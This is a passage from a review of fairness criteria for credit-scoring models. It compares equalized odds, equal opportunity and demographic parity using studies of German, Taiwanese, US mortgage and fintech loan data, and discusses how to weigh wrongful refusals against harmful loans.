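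Researchers have found cheaper substitutes, though each needs an assumption. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, assume that people would repay a new loan as they repay the credit they already have. This gives an outcome even for people the hypothetical lender would refuse, but it leaves out anyone without a credit file, and a new loan might make default more likely. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, look for applicants whom one lender refused and another approved. The second lender's records show whether the first made a mistake.

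*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* compares groups by the profit from their loans, which a loan book does record, instead of by error rates. The paper acknowledges that this can't detect every kind of discrimination. A lender could refuse a random half of the creditworthy applicants in one group, offer the rest fair terms, and still earn the same return on each group.

### Small groups and inferred race

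Some groups are so small that their error rates are unreliable even when every outcome is available. The smallest dataset that Kozodoi and colleagues used has 400 test cases, of which about 76 are people under 25. If these people default at the dataset's average rate, their FPR depends on about 23 defaulters, and its standard error could be as high as 10 percentage points. Elzayn and colleagues include a state in their error-rate comparisons if it has at least five Black repeat applicants with the relevant outcome. With five applicants, one different decision changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

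Group membership may also be uncertain. US mortgage records include applicants' race, but the law generally bars lenders from collecting it for other loans, so auditors have to estimate it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* used BISG probabilities as weights. The lending platform supplied them and also estimated gender from first names. Repeating the analysis with each borrower's most likely group gave similar results.

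Random mistakes in these labels make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that 20% of the people labeled as members of each group belong to the other, and that the mistakes are unrelated to credit. True TPRs of 0.80 and 0.70 would then appear as 0.78 and 0.72, which shrinks a 10-point gap to 6 points. The audit cites research suggesting that estimates based on inferred race can substantially understate racial disparities. If the mistakes are related to income or credit history, however, the estimated gap could be too small or too large.

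### Is the gap larger than chance?

Hurlin and colleagues propose a chi-squared test to decide whether a gap is larger than chance would explain. To test equal opportunity, an auditor takes only the people who repaid and counts how many the model approved and refused in each group. The auditor then calculates the four counts expected if approval were unrelated to group, keeping the same totals. For each count, the auditor squares the difference between the actual and expected numbers and divides by the expected number, then adds up the four results. A fair model would produce a sum above 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

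For equalized odds, the auditor does the same calculation for defaulters and adds the two totals. The limit is then 5.99. Model 1 gives these results:

| | Repayers | Defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| Actual approvals: A, B | 720, 560 | 30, 40 |
| Expected approvals: A, B | 678, 602 | 23, 47 |
| Test statistic | 22.8 | 3.7 |

Both of Model 1's gaps are 10 points, but only the TPR gap is statistically significant, because the sample has far fewer defaulters than repayers. The combined statistic is 26.5 for Model 1 and 25.6 for Model 2, so both fail the equalized odds test. The test squares the differences before adding them, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel as they do in the signed average index.

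The test helps an auditor judge whether a gap is real, but not whether it is large enough to matter. A model that passes may still be unfair, because the test can miss a gap in a small sample. With a tenth as many applicants and the same error rates, Model 1 would pass, with a statistic of only 2.7. In a very large sample, a model can fail because of a tiny gap, such as TPRs of 80% and 79.5% with 100,000 repayers in each group.

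Hurlin and colleagues first tried their method on 1,000 German loans, 310 to women and 690 to men. They built six types of scoring model and tested each against six definitions of fairness. Most combinations failed when the models used gender and passed when they didn't. One exception was a neural network that still failed demographic parity, which suggests that other variables together acted as a proxy for gender.

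Small technical choices also affected the results. One decision tree passed, but when the researchers slightly changed the range of settings the software could choose from, the software produced a tree that failed almost every test. Treating every applicant as if they had no telephone made the second tree pass and hardly changed its accuracy. That repair may not work on new applicants, because the researchers built, tested and adjusted the model on the same 1,000 loans, and if they tried enough changes, one may pass by luck.

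In a second application, Hurlin and colleagues used data on 25,983 credit card clients in Taiwan and kept a third of the records for testing. Only two of the six models failed demographic parity, and one of those also failed equal opportunity. They attribute the small number of failures to a weak relationship between gender and default, not to a lack of data. Both datasets contain only people who already had credit, so neither can show how a lender treated the applicants it refused.

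### Eight methods on seven datasets

In an earlier study, Kozodoi and colleagues compared eight fairness methods on seven credit datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 people. The protected group was people under 25, who made up 2% to 20% of each dataset. The researchers assumed that a good loan earns about 27 cents per euro and that a default loses about the same on average. This makes defaults much less costly relative to good loans than under the four-to-one ratio used by the Philadelphia Fed's researchers.

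The table shows the average change compared with a model without a fairness constraint. A negative change in the separation index means a smaller gap.

| Method | What it does | Profit | Separation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Rebalances the training data by group and outcome | −23% | −61% |
| Disparate impact remover | Makes the groups' data look more alike | −11% | −4.5% |
| Prejudice remover | Penalizes predictions that depend on the group | −4% | −9% |
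| Adversarial debiasing | Penalizes predictions that reveal the group | −14% | −3% |
| Meta fair algorithm | Trains the model under a fairness limit | −7% | +21% |
| Reject option classification | Changes uncertain decisions to favor the protected group | −31% | −75% |
| Equalized odds processor | Applies the method of Hardt and colleagues | −60% | +11% |
| Platt scaling | Recalibrates the scores within each group | −27% | +108% |

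The equalized odds processor did worst on profit. It lowered the index it is meant to reduce in four datasets and raised it in three, and the average index across all seven fell from 0.22 to 0.17. The average percentage change, an 11% increase, is misleading because two of the three increases were from small starting values and so were large in percentage terms. In the Taiwanese data, for example, the index rose from 0.09 to 0.19, while in another dataset it fell from 0.41 to 0.04.

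The poor result for profit is also hard to reconcile with the experiments by Cruz and Hardt, in which separate cutoffs for each group matched or beat every other method. The way Kozodoi and colleagues applied the method may partly explain the difference. In the dataset of 150,000 people, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.85 to 0.59. A drop that large suggests the method discarded most of the information in the scores, as it would if it replaced them with yes-or-no decisions.

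Kozodoi and colleagues also looked for the best combinations of profit and fairness. Bringing the index below 0.2 cost about 5% of profit on average, and reducing it to zero cost more than 35%. The 5% figure is probably optimistic, because the ordinary model's average index was already below 0.2 in three of the datasets. The researchers also picked the best combinations after seeing the test results, which a lender can't do in advance. The 0.2 target is also lenient, since a model that just meets it could approve young repayers and young defaulters almost 20 percentage points less often than older ones.

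### Why the index follows approval rates

The separation index and the demographic parity gap ranked models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.95. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that analysts need only one of the two criteria and recommend separation. But the formula for the index may account for much of the correlation.

Their preprint defines the index as the signed average index, |a + b|/2, where a is the FPR gap and b the TPR gap. If both groups have the same repayment rate p, the gap in approval rates is

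(1 − p)a + pb.

Both formulas average the same two gaps. The index gives them equal weight, while the approval gap weights them by the shares of defaulters and repayers. If half the applicants would repay, the two measures are identical.

The measures would be correlated even if the two error gaps, a and b, were unrelated. If a and b vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between the two averages, before taking absolute values, is 0.93 when 70% of applicants repay and 0.78 when 90% do. Methods that mainly make a model stricter or more lenient towards one group move both gaps in the same direction, which strengthens the correlation. Differences in repayment rates between groups can weaken it, because they affect approval rates without necessarily affecting either error gap.

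The correlation of 0.95 is therefore weak evidence that demographic parity and equalized odds usually agree. Model 2, for example, scores zero on the index but has an 11-point gap in approval rates. Comparing the approval gap with the mean absolute gap would be a better test, because opposite errors don't cancel in the mean absolute gap. The mortgage data are another reason for doubt. Across 40 US states, Elzayn and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.47 between the gap in denial rates and their version of the equal opportunity gap. Their figure compares states and the 0.95 compares models, so the two are not directly comparable.

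### Separate cutoffs for lower-income areas

Meursault and colleagues used a random sample of US credit files from 2000 to 2021 to compare people in lower-income areas with people elsewhere. An area counted as lower-income if its median income was below 80% of the median for its metropolitan area, or for its state if it was outside one. People counted as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within two years. The study assumed that a lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan.

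With a single cutoff, the lender approved 85% of repayers in lower-income areas and 91% elsewhere. The scores also predicted repayment less well in lower-income areas, even though the models did not use location. To close the gap in true positive rates, the researchers lowered the cutoff for lower-income areas and left the other unchanged, so no one lost access to a loan.

Closing the gap cost about 0.6% of profit with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. XGBoost with equal TPRs still earned more than an older type of model, logistic regression, with a single cutoff, so the lender could more than recover this cost by upgrading its model. Equal opportunity cost far more in the illustration by Hardt and colleagues, but they compared racial groups, used older data and assumed different costs.

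More people who would default also received loans under the lower cutoff. According to Meursault and colleagues, approved repayers rose from 58.6% to 68.2% of the population in lower-income areas, and approved defaulters rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. These figures are hard to reconcile with their other results. A rise of 9.6 percentage points in approved repayers would raise the TPR by at least 9.6 points, but the gap was only about 6 points. With a four-to-one cost ratio, the extra lending would also have increased profit rather than reduced it. Both kinds of approval clearly increased, but the size of the increases is unclear.

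The study combines the customers of many lenders, so an individual bank might face a different trade-off. It also provides no direct evidence about race or personal income, because the credit files contain neither.

### Mortgages under six definitions

Elzayn and colleagues tested six definitions of fairness on US mortgages. They used 211.8 million applications from 2004 to 2023 and matched 39.3 million approved loans to repayment records. Within two years, 8.3% of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on payments, compared with 5.5% of Hispanic, 2.3% of white and 1.8% of Asian borrowers.

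To study error rates, the researchers needed people who had applied for the same mortgage more than once. The data don't identify individuals, so they used an algorithm to group nearly identical applications. They could check the groups because nobody can take out two first mortgages on the same property, so a group containing two such loans must have combined different people. They estimate that more than 92% of the groups each represented a single applicant.

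They then checked whether any lender had refused the repeat applicants who received a mortgage between 2018 and 2021. Among borrowers who later defaulted, about 15% had received only approvals, with little difference between Black and white borrowers. Among those who repaid, the share with only approvals was 6 percentage points lower for Black borrowers than for white borrowers. False denials were therefore more common for Black applicants in this sample, while false approvals were about equally common for both groups.

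Treating these differences as the TPR and FPR gaps gives about 0.03 for the signed average index, the balanced-accuracy gap and the mean absolute gap, and 0.06 for the larger of the two gaps. All four values are within the 0.1 tolerance that some analysts use, even though creditworthy Black borrowers were more likely to have been refused.

However, these shares are not ordinary error rates. The sample leaves out people who applied only once and people refused by every lender. Differences in how much groups shop around can also create a gap between them. Suppose lenders approve 80% of repayers in both groups, and everyone refused by the first lender tries a second. If half of those approved by the first lender also apply elsewhere, 57% of the repayers in the sample will have only approvals. If a quarter do, the figure is 44%. The group that shops around less would appear to suffer more false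 denials even though lenders treated both groups equally.

The other definitions gave mixed results:

- **Demographic parity.** Lenders refused Black applicants more often than white applicants in every state.
- **Predictive parity.** Approved Black borrowers also defaulted more often in every state. The national gap ranged from 2 to 13 percentage points over the period.
- **Conditional demographic parity.** This compares applicants with similar finances. Lenders still refused Black applicants more often, but the estimated gap varied more than sixfold depending on the method and on which characteristics the researchers took into account.
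- **Marginal outcome test.** This compares borrowers who received one approval and one refusal, and so were probably near the cutoff. Black and Hispanic borrowers in this position defaulted more often than white ones, which suggests that lenders applied a slightly lower standard to them.
- **Representativeness.** The researchers ranked applicants by predicted risk and compared the safest ones with those whom lenders actually approved. Black applicants were slightly over-represented among the approved.

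The marginal outcome test avoids the problem of infra-marginality because it ignores people far from the cutoff. Its result still depends on whether the groups apply to similar lenders. If Black applicants more often apply to lenders with low standards, their marginal borrowers will be riskier even if each lender uses the same cutoff for both groups.

A lender that predicted risk accurately and used the same cutoff for everyone would pass the marginal outcome test but would usually fail both parts of equalized odds. The mortgage data instead fail the marginal outcome test and approximately pass the part of equalized odds that concerns defaulters. One possible reason is that lenders' models underestimate risk for Black applicants. At every credit score, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and the researchers' own model also underestimated Black applicants' risk when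 it left out race. Lenders may also consider factors other than default risk, or may be trying to approve more minority borrowers.

The measures also ranked the states differently for fairness. No state was in the top ten on all six measures, or in the bottom ten on all six. States with larger gaps in denial rates tended to have smaller violations on the marginal outcome test, with a correlation of −0.41.

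### Profit on fintech loans

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* examines 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. It compares the internal rate of return across groups of borrowers, which is the annual interest rate at which the repayments are worth exactly as much as the money lent. If a lender estimates risk accurately and sets interest rates to match, its returns should be similar across groups. A higher return from one group suggests that its members paid too much for their level of risk.

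| Borrowers | Annual return |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

By this test, Black borrowers and men received relatively favorable prices. The lender's caution about risk does not explain the difference, because the lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, so the lender should have earned more from them. A simulation in which every approved applicant accepted the first offer showed a similar pattern, so shopping around is an unlikely explanation.

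The most likely cause was miscalibration. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same variables, without race or gender. The substitute underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. The platform's actual interest rates fit this explanation, because among borrowers charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

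The audit covers one company's loan prices, not its approval decisions, so it can't show whether the company refused creditworthy Black or female applicants more often than other creditworthy applicants. It therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the finding on false denials in the mortgage market.

### Who is disadvantaged?

The studies point to different groups, partly because they measure different things.

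| Evidence | Comparison | Who does worse |
|---|---|---|
| Credit files | Approval of repayers | People in lower-income areas |
| Mortgages | Denial rates | Black applicants |
| Mortgages | Refusals among repayers | Black applicants |
| Mortgages | Approvals among defaulters | No clear difference |
| Mortgages | Default rates near the cutoff | White applicants, who face a slightly higher standard |
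| Fintech loans | Return to the lender | Women, and borrowers who are not Black |

These findings can all be true at once. Suppose the lender in the original example gives a score of 0.80 to 100 people in Group B who have only a 60% chance of repaying, and approves them. The lender now applies a lower standard to Group B, because it approves nobody in Group A with less than a 96% chance of repaying. But Group B's TPR rises only from 0.70 to 0.775, which is still below Group A's 0.80, so the lender still refuses a larger share of creditworthy people in Group B than in Group A.

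Correcting the scores would remove the lower standard but widen the TPR gap from 2.5 percentage points to 10. The fintech audit suggests a similar conflict could arise in practice. The researchers estimate that using race and gender to correct the miscalibration would lower the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 points, raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points, and raise women's approval rate by 1.5 points. The audit doesn't report how many of the Black applicants who lost approval would have repaid, so the effect on the TPR is unknown.

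## Which error harms the borrower, and how much each should weigh

Correcting the fintech lender's risk scores would mean refusing some Black applicants who now get loans. Whether they would be worse off depends on how much a default harms a borrower compared with a refusal. Anyone who combines the two error gaps into one number has to make the same comparison, even if only by choosing whether to add or subtract the gaps.

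### The case for counting both errors

Kozodoi and colleagues defend equalized odds from the borrower's side. Their argument has six steps:

1. Laws against credit discrimination aim to give every group an equal opportunity for financial well-being.
2. An applicant who could have repaid but gets no loan misses a chance to improve their position.
3. An applicant who gets a loan they can't repay ends up in debt and finds it harder to borrow later. This can be worse than missing out on a loan.
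4. A fair rule therefore has to take account of both errors.
5. Demographic parity fails to do so. If one group is less able to repay and the lender approves the same share of each, more of that group's members default.
6. Equalized odds lets approval rates differ but holds both error rates equal, so it suits credit better.

Kozodoi and colleagues add that equalized odds would be unsuitable if one decision were always better for the applicant, as in college admission. Their argument therefore holds only if some borrowers are worse off with a loan than without one. They don't estimate how many are, or by how much. Both depend partly on what counts as default, since falling 90 days behind on one account may do far less damage than losing a home.

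The last step is the weakest. Equalized odds doesn't take costs into account, so a lender applies it the same way whether a default is ruinous or minor. It also doesn't prevent the outcome in step 5. When the lender in the invented example met equalized odds by lottery, it approved 27% of would-be defaulters in each group, which was 27 people in Group A and 55 in Group B, because Group B has twice as many. Under the most profitable version of demographic parity, the numbers were 24 and 40. The objection to demographic parity is stronger if the lender instead raises Group B's approval rate to Group A's 75%, because 100 borrowers in Group B would then default, compared with 30 in Group A.

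When a model satisfies equalized odds, nobody has to weigh the two errors against each other, because repayers face the same risk of refusal in every group and defaulters face the same risk of a bad loan. Few real models satisfy the condition exactly, though, and an auditor who finds gaps in both error rates still has to decide how to compare them.

### The case for counting only refusals

On the opposing view, credit is a good that lenders distribute, and only people who qualified for it but were denied have a complaint. Kumar and colleagues call credit essential to financial well-being in America and say unequal access to it is a significant factor in economic disparities between groups. Someone who holds this view can accept that default hurts borrowers and still deny that the lender wrongs them by approving the loan, because they asked for it and may have preferred to take the risk. The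 obvious reply is that the lender often knows the odds better than the applicant does.

*Fair Models in Credit* reports a rule of thumb: if a model may limit someone's opportunities, as in predicting default, the priority is to reduce false positives, and if it leads to a favorable outcome, the priority is to reduce false negatives. For a lender, both cases give priority to reducing wrongful refusals, which are false positives in a model that predicts default and false negatives in one that predicts repayment. The rule does not protect people from bad loans in either case.

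Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, make the assumption explicit by listing how much each decision harms the applicant. They treat approval as access to a resource and study two lists. One assigns the same harm to every refusal, so equalizing the groups' average harm amounts to demographic parity. The other assigns harm only to refusing applicants who would have repaid, so equalizing average harm amounts to a variant of equal opportunity. This variant divides wrongful refusals by all applicants in the group, so Model 1's figures would be 18% and 24% instead of 20% and 30%. Neither list assigns any harm to approving an applicant who defaults.

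### What the plus or minus sign assumes

Suppose a wrongful refusal harms a borrower by 1 unit and a bad loan harms them by w units. If w is 2, a bad loan is twice as harmful. If w is 0, it does no harm. If w is negative, even a borrower who defaults is better off for having had the money. The difference in harm between the groups, Group B minus Group A, is then

FNR gap + w × FPR gap.

A positive result means that Group B is worse off.

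| Harm of a bad loan (w) | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.30 |

Apart from sign, half the figure at w = −1 is the signed average index, and half the figure at w = 1 is the balanced-accuracy gap. An analyst who judges fairness by the signed average index in effect counts a bad loan as a benefit to the group that gets it, equal in size to the harm of a wrongful refusal. An analyst who uses the balanced-accuracy gap counts the same loan as an equally large harm. Equal opportunity corresponds to w = 0. Statistical tests cannot determine which value of w to use, because the choice depends on a judgment about what is good for borrowers.

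Under Model 1, Group B is worse off if w is below 1, because the lender refuses more of its repayers, while Group A is worse off if w is above 1, because the lender approves more of its defaulters. Under Model 2, Group B is worse off whenever w is above −1, so people who disagree about the harm of a bad loan could still agree that the model is unfair to Group B.

Kozodoi and colleagues think a default can be worse than a missed loan, which would put w above 1, but the formula in their preprint corresponds to w = −1. It adds a group's higher FPR to its lower FNR, so a group seems better treated when the lender approves more of its defaulters. If the lender switches from Model 1 to Model 2, 40 more people in Group B get loans they can't repay, and the index improves from 0.10 to 0.

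Their description of the index, however, suggests that they meant to count both errors as errors. They call it an average absolute difference in the two error rates, and say that positive differences show one group to have "a lower misclassification rate". This is an inference from their wording, because they don't discuss the sign, and they may simply have followed the formula in the AIF360 toolkit.

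The verdict can also depend on whether an auditor compares error rates or total harm. Per 1,000 applicants, Model 1 causes 180 + 30w units of harm in Group A and 240 + 40w in Group B. Group B's total is a third higher at any weight of zero or more, so changing the weight never reverses the verdict on totals. A would-be defaulter in Group A is more likely to get a bad loan, but Group B has twice as many would-be defaulters. Rates are better for judging the risk to each individual, and totals are better for judging the damage to a community.

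### How a loan changes a credit score

Liu and colleagues, in their work on delayed impact, replace the fixed weight with a model of what happens to borrowers afterwards. They measure well-being by a credit score that runs from 300 to 850 points. In their simulations, repaying a loan raises the score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, while a refusal leaves it unchanged. If an applicant's chance of repaying is p, a loan changes their score on average by

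75p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 2/3. With a four-to-one cost ratio, the lender's own cutoff is 0.80, so applicants between the two cutoffs would gain from loans that the lender would rather not make.

As a lender approves more of a group, the group's average score first rises and then falls, and it can end up lower than it started. Liu and colleagues call a drop below the starting score active harm. They call it relative harm if the group does worse than it would have under a profit-maximizing lender. The profit-maximizing lender never causes active harm in their model, because they assume it is more cautious than the borrower needs to be.

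A fairness rule can make a lender approve so many members of a group that the group's average credit score falls. Suppose 200 of a group's 1,000 members have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 800 have a 50% chance. Approving only the 200 raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. If demographic parity makes the lender approve 600, the average falls by 4.5 points.

Equal opportunity can also cause active harm. Under both criteria, the risk is greatest when the protected group is small, because the lender earns most of its profit from the larger group, sets its policy mainly to suit that group, and then adjusts its policy for the smaller group to meet the criterion.

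Liu and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, equal opportunity helps the lower-scoring group whenever demographic parity does, and also in some cases where demographic parity harms it. The two groups' scores must have the same distribution except that one is shifted downwards, the chance of repaying must rise linearly with the score, and approving everyone above the lower-scoring group's average would have to raise that average.

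Outside those conditions, neither criterion is always better. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if its members differ widely in risk. Suppose that group has 1,000 members, of whom 600 have a 99% chance of repaying and 400 have a 10% chance. In the other group, 700 have a 90% chance and 300 have a 70% chance. If the lender approves anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, it approves 60% of the disadvantaged group and 70% of the other. But it approves 94% of the disadvantaged group's repayers and only 75% of the other group's, so one way to satisfy equal opportunity is to refuse more people in the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity never reduces lending to the group with the lower approval rate.

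Liu and colleagues ran their simulation on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had analyzed, limited to Black and white people and weighted as 18% and 82% of the population. When a default cost the lender four times what a good loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity changed it by about as much as profit maximization did. When a default cost ten times as much, neither criterion lowered the group's average, because the lender was cautious enough to leave room for more lending.

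The simulation supports the worry that bad loans can hurt the group a rule is meant to help. It is weaker evidence for equalized odds, because Liu and colleagues did not test that rule and equal opportunity avoided active harm at both cost ratios without any limit on false approvals. They also assumed the changes of 75 and 150 points rather than estimating them from borrowers' records.

They suggest that a lender could instead target the outcome directly, by choosing the cutoff that most raises the protected group's average score while keeping the loss of profit below a fixed limit. Such a lender would approve more people than one that maximizes profit, but would avoid lending to those whom a loan would probably hurt. It would also need a far better model of how loans change people's finances than one that changes scores by a fixed number of points.

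### What if a refusal also does damage?

The assumption that matters most may be that refusals are harmless. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a declined application can lower a credit score, but consider the effect small compared with that of a default. In several of their simulations, Valdrighi and colleagues keep the same score changes for repayment and default but subtract 50 points for a refusal. A loan is then better than a refusal for anyone whose chance of repaying is above about 44%, instead of 67%.

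This reverses the ranking of policies for Group B in the invented example, where 500 people have a 96% chance of repaying, 100 have an 80% chance and 400 have a 60% chance. The table shows the average change in the group's credit scores.

| Policy for Group B | Refusal costs nothing | Refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1: approve 60% | +36.0 | +16.0 |
| Raise the TPR to Group A's 80% | +34.0 | +20.7 |
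| Raise the approval rate to Group A's 75% | +33.8 | +21.3 |
| Approve everyone | +30.0 | +30.0 |

If refusals are harmless, Model 1 is the best policy for Group B and both fairness criteria cause relative harm, but if a refusal does as much harm as losing 50 points, Model 1 is the worst policy in the table. Neither paper estimates the harm of a refusal from data, and it probably differs between a family that needs a car to get to work and one that wants a newer television. Until someone measures it, nobody can use the model to determine whether extra lending helps or harms people near the cutoff.

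Valdrighi and colleagues mainly ask whether a lender that loses money today on a fairer policy can earn it back later. They drew 500,000 simulated applicants from the same credit data, 88% of them white and 12% Black. The lender chose its cutoffs by giving fairness a weight between 0 and 1, and the applicants then returned with their new scores. In the main simulation, a default cost five times what a good loan earned.

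The effect on the lender's later losses depended on the kind of fairness it pursued. When it tried to reduce refusals in the worst-off group, it lowered the cutoff for Black applicants and left the one for white applicants almost unchanged at about 600. At fairness weights up to about 0.2, its later losses fell because some of the new borrowers repaid and returned as lower-risk applicants. When the lender tried to equalize refusal rates, it also raised the cutoff for white applicants, to 700 at a weight near 0.4. It lost more on white applicants than it gained on Black applicants, so its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

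The case for extra lending also got stronger as the reward for repayment grew. When repaying raised a score by 37.5 points, every fairness weight below about 0.09 had a higher alternative that was better for the lender or the worst-off group and worse for neither. That threshold rose to 0.19 with a reward of 75 points and 0.27 with a reward of 150.

Another of their simulations shows how a lender's accuracy can improve because its loans did harm. In this version, a default lowered a borrower's score and nothing could raise it. Extra lending made Black applicants less likely to repay, yet the lender made fewer errors in the next round. Some of its new borrowers had defaulted and lost points, so the lender correctly refused them when they applied again.

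Counting wrongful refusals can mislead in a similar way. If refusals damage people's prospects more than defaults do, some wrongly refused applicants will no longer be creditworthy when they reapply. A second refusal would then count as correct. An auditor who tracked only wrongful refusals could therefore mistake the harm from earlier ones for an improvement.

Other researchers have extended the model of Liu and colleagues or used its lending rule. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) calculates where repayment rates settle after repeated rounds of lending under equal opportunity and demographic parity, for different assumptions about how loans change borrowers. It also considers training for borrowers, which could reduce the harm of extra lending without refusing anyone a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) sorts the credit scores into ten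 classes and finds that Black people were less likely to repay than white people in the same class. If so, using the same score cutoff for everyone would, on average, help Black borrowers less than white borrowers or hurt them more.

### Comparing the balance of errors

An auditor can check whether the lender strikes the same balance between the two errors in each group, instead of choosing one weight for everyone. The legal scholar Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. In her view, a difference in this ratio is not unfair in itself but is a reason to suspect unfairness, because the tool may rely on biased data or compound an earlier injustice. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) lists equality of this ratio as an existing measure called "treatment equality".

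The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a related proposal by Babic and Johnson King, who argue that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group. They also use the ratio, and treat a difference in it between groups as initial evidence of unfairness. On this view, a lender who accepts six wrongful refusals to avoid one bad loan in one group, but only three in another, may care less about the first group's good borrowers.

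Hellman writes in some places of a ratio of errors and in others of a ratio of error rates. The two can disagree completely, as the invented example shows. (Her main example is criminal justice, where a false positive is someone wrongly rated as risky, so the table puts false denials on top.)

| | Group A | Group B, Model 1 | Group B, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False denials ÷ false approvals | 180/30 = 6 | 240/40 = 6 | 240/80 = 3 |
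| FNR ÷ FPR | 0.20/0.30 = 0.67 | 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 | 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 |

An auditor who counts errors would suspect Model 2 but not Model 1, while one who divides the rates would suspect Model 1 and find little difference under Model 2.

The ratio also changes with the repayment rate, which is a serious objection to it as a sign of bias. If p is a group's repayment rate,

false denials ÷ false approvals = (FNR ÷ FPR) × p/(1 − p).

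A lender can therefore have identical error rates in both groups and still fail the comparison of counts. Under the lottery that satisfied equalized odds, the lender made nine wrongful refusals for every bad loan in Group A and four for every bad loan in Group B. These ratios differed only because 90% of Group A would repay, compared with 80% of Group B.

Dividing one rate by the other removes this direct effect, but differences in risk can still change the ratio. In the earlier example of Groups C and D, the lender gave the same treatment to people with the same chance of repaying, but the FNR divided by the FPR is 0.29 in Group C and 2 in Group D.

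These examples do not refute Hellman's claim, since she treats an unequal ratio only as a reason to look further. But if repayment rates differ between most groups, auditors would find unequal ratios almost everywhere and learn little from them. Equal ratios are not reassuring either, since both errors can still be far more common in one group than in the other.

Her preferred remedy is better prediction. She suggests, for example, that housing instability might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones, in which case a model could use it for white defendants only. Better prediction would not necessarily equalize the ratios, because halving both kinds of error leaves their ratio unchanged. But fewer people would suffer either error, which matters more to them than the balance between the two.

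### Criteria from people without AI expertise

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people to devise their own fairness tests for a credit model. None had training or professional experience in AI, and 12 had previously been approved for a loan. The model rated applicants in the German credit data as good or bad risks and was right 76% of the time.

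In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants first described fairness in their own words. The researchers then explained eight existing measures, including equal opportunity and equalized odds, and helped participants turn their ideas into something a computer could check. They produced 47 criteria:

| Type of criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| Rules about which information the model may use, or how much it should count | 18 |
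| An existing measure of outcomes | 15 |
| A combination of existing measures | 8 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 |

Three of the six new measures, each from a different participant, used the overall false negative rate, which is the share of all creditworthy applicants whom the model rates as bad risks. These measures did not compare groups, because the participants considered a model unfair if it turned away too many good borrowers from any background. A lender could refuse half the good borrowers in every group and still satisfy equal opportunity.

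One participant required that, among bad risks who wanted short loans, foreign workers and other applicants have the same chance of a good rating from the model. This criterion equalizes the rate of false approvals between the two groups, but it doesn't show whether the participant thought a false approval helps or harms the borrower.

Another participant applied equal opportunity to unskilled workers, a group that discrimination law does not usually protect. Of the 15 criteria that used an existing measure, 13 concerned characteristics without legal protection. Participants who combined measures always required the model to pass every one, and most would tolerate a deviation of no more than 20%.

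The study gives some support to the view that wrongful refusals matter most, but only three of the 47 criteria do so directly. The researchers recruited a small sample through a university's public postings and social media, and they did not ask participants to compare the harm of a refusal with that of a default. More than a third of the criteria concerned the information the model used, such as gender or whether an applicant had a telephone, and error-rate measures cannot test those.

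## Whether fairness requires equal error rates

How to weigh the two error gaps matters only if the gaps are morally important, and philosophers disagree about whether they are. Some think unequal error rates can be unfair in themselves, some treat them as a reason to suspect unfairness, and others deny that they measure unfairness at all.

### Equalized odds as equality of opportunity

One argument for equalized odds starts from political philosophy. John Rawls held that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects whatever their social background. Economists later expressed this idea mathematically by separating "effort", which is everything we may hold a person responsible for, from "circumstance", which is everything else. A policy gives equal opportunity if people with the same effort face the same distribution of outcomes whatever their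 circumstances.

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, apply this to predictive models. They treat the model as the policy and group membership as the circumstance. They replace effort with what a person ought to receive based on the things they are responsible for, or loosely, what the person deserves. A person's advantage is what they get minus what they deserve. Equal opportunity then requires that people who deserve the same have the same chances of each level of advantage, whatever their group.

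Equalized odds follows from two further assumptions. What an applicant gets is the decision, worth 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. What an applicant deserves is given by the outcome, 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would default. The possible advantages are then:

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (deserves 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Would default (deserves 0) | +1 | 0 |

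Repayers differ only in whether they suffer the −1, and the FNR is the share who do. Defaulters differ only in whether they receive the +1, and the FPR is the share who do. Equal chances within each row therefore mean equal FNRs and equal FPRs, which is equalized odds.

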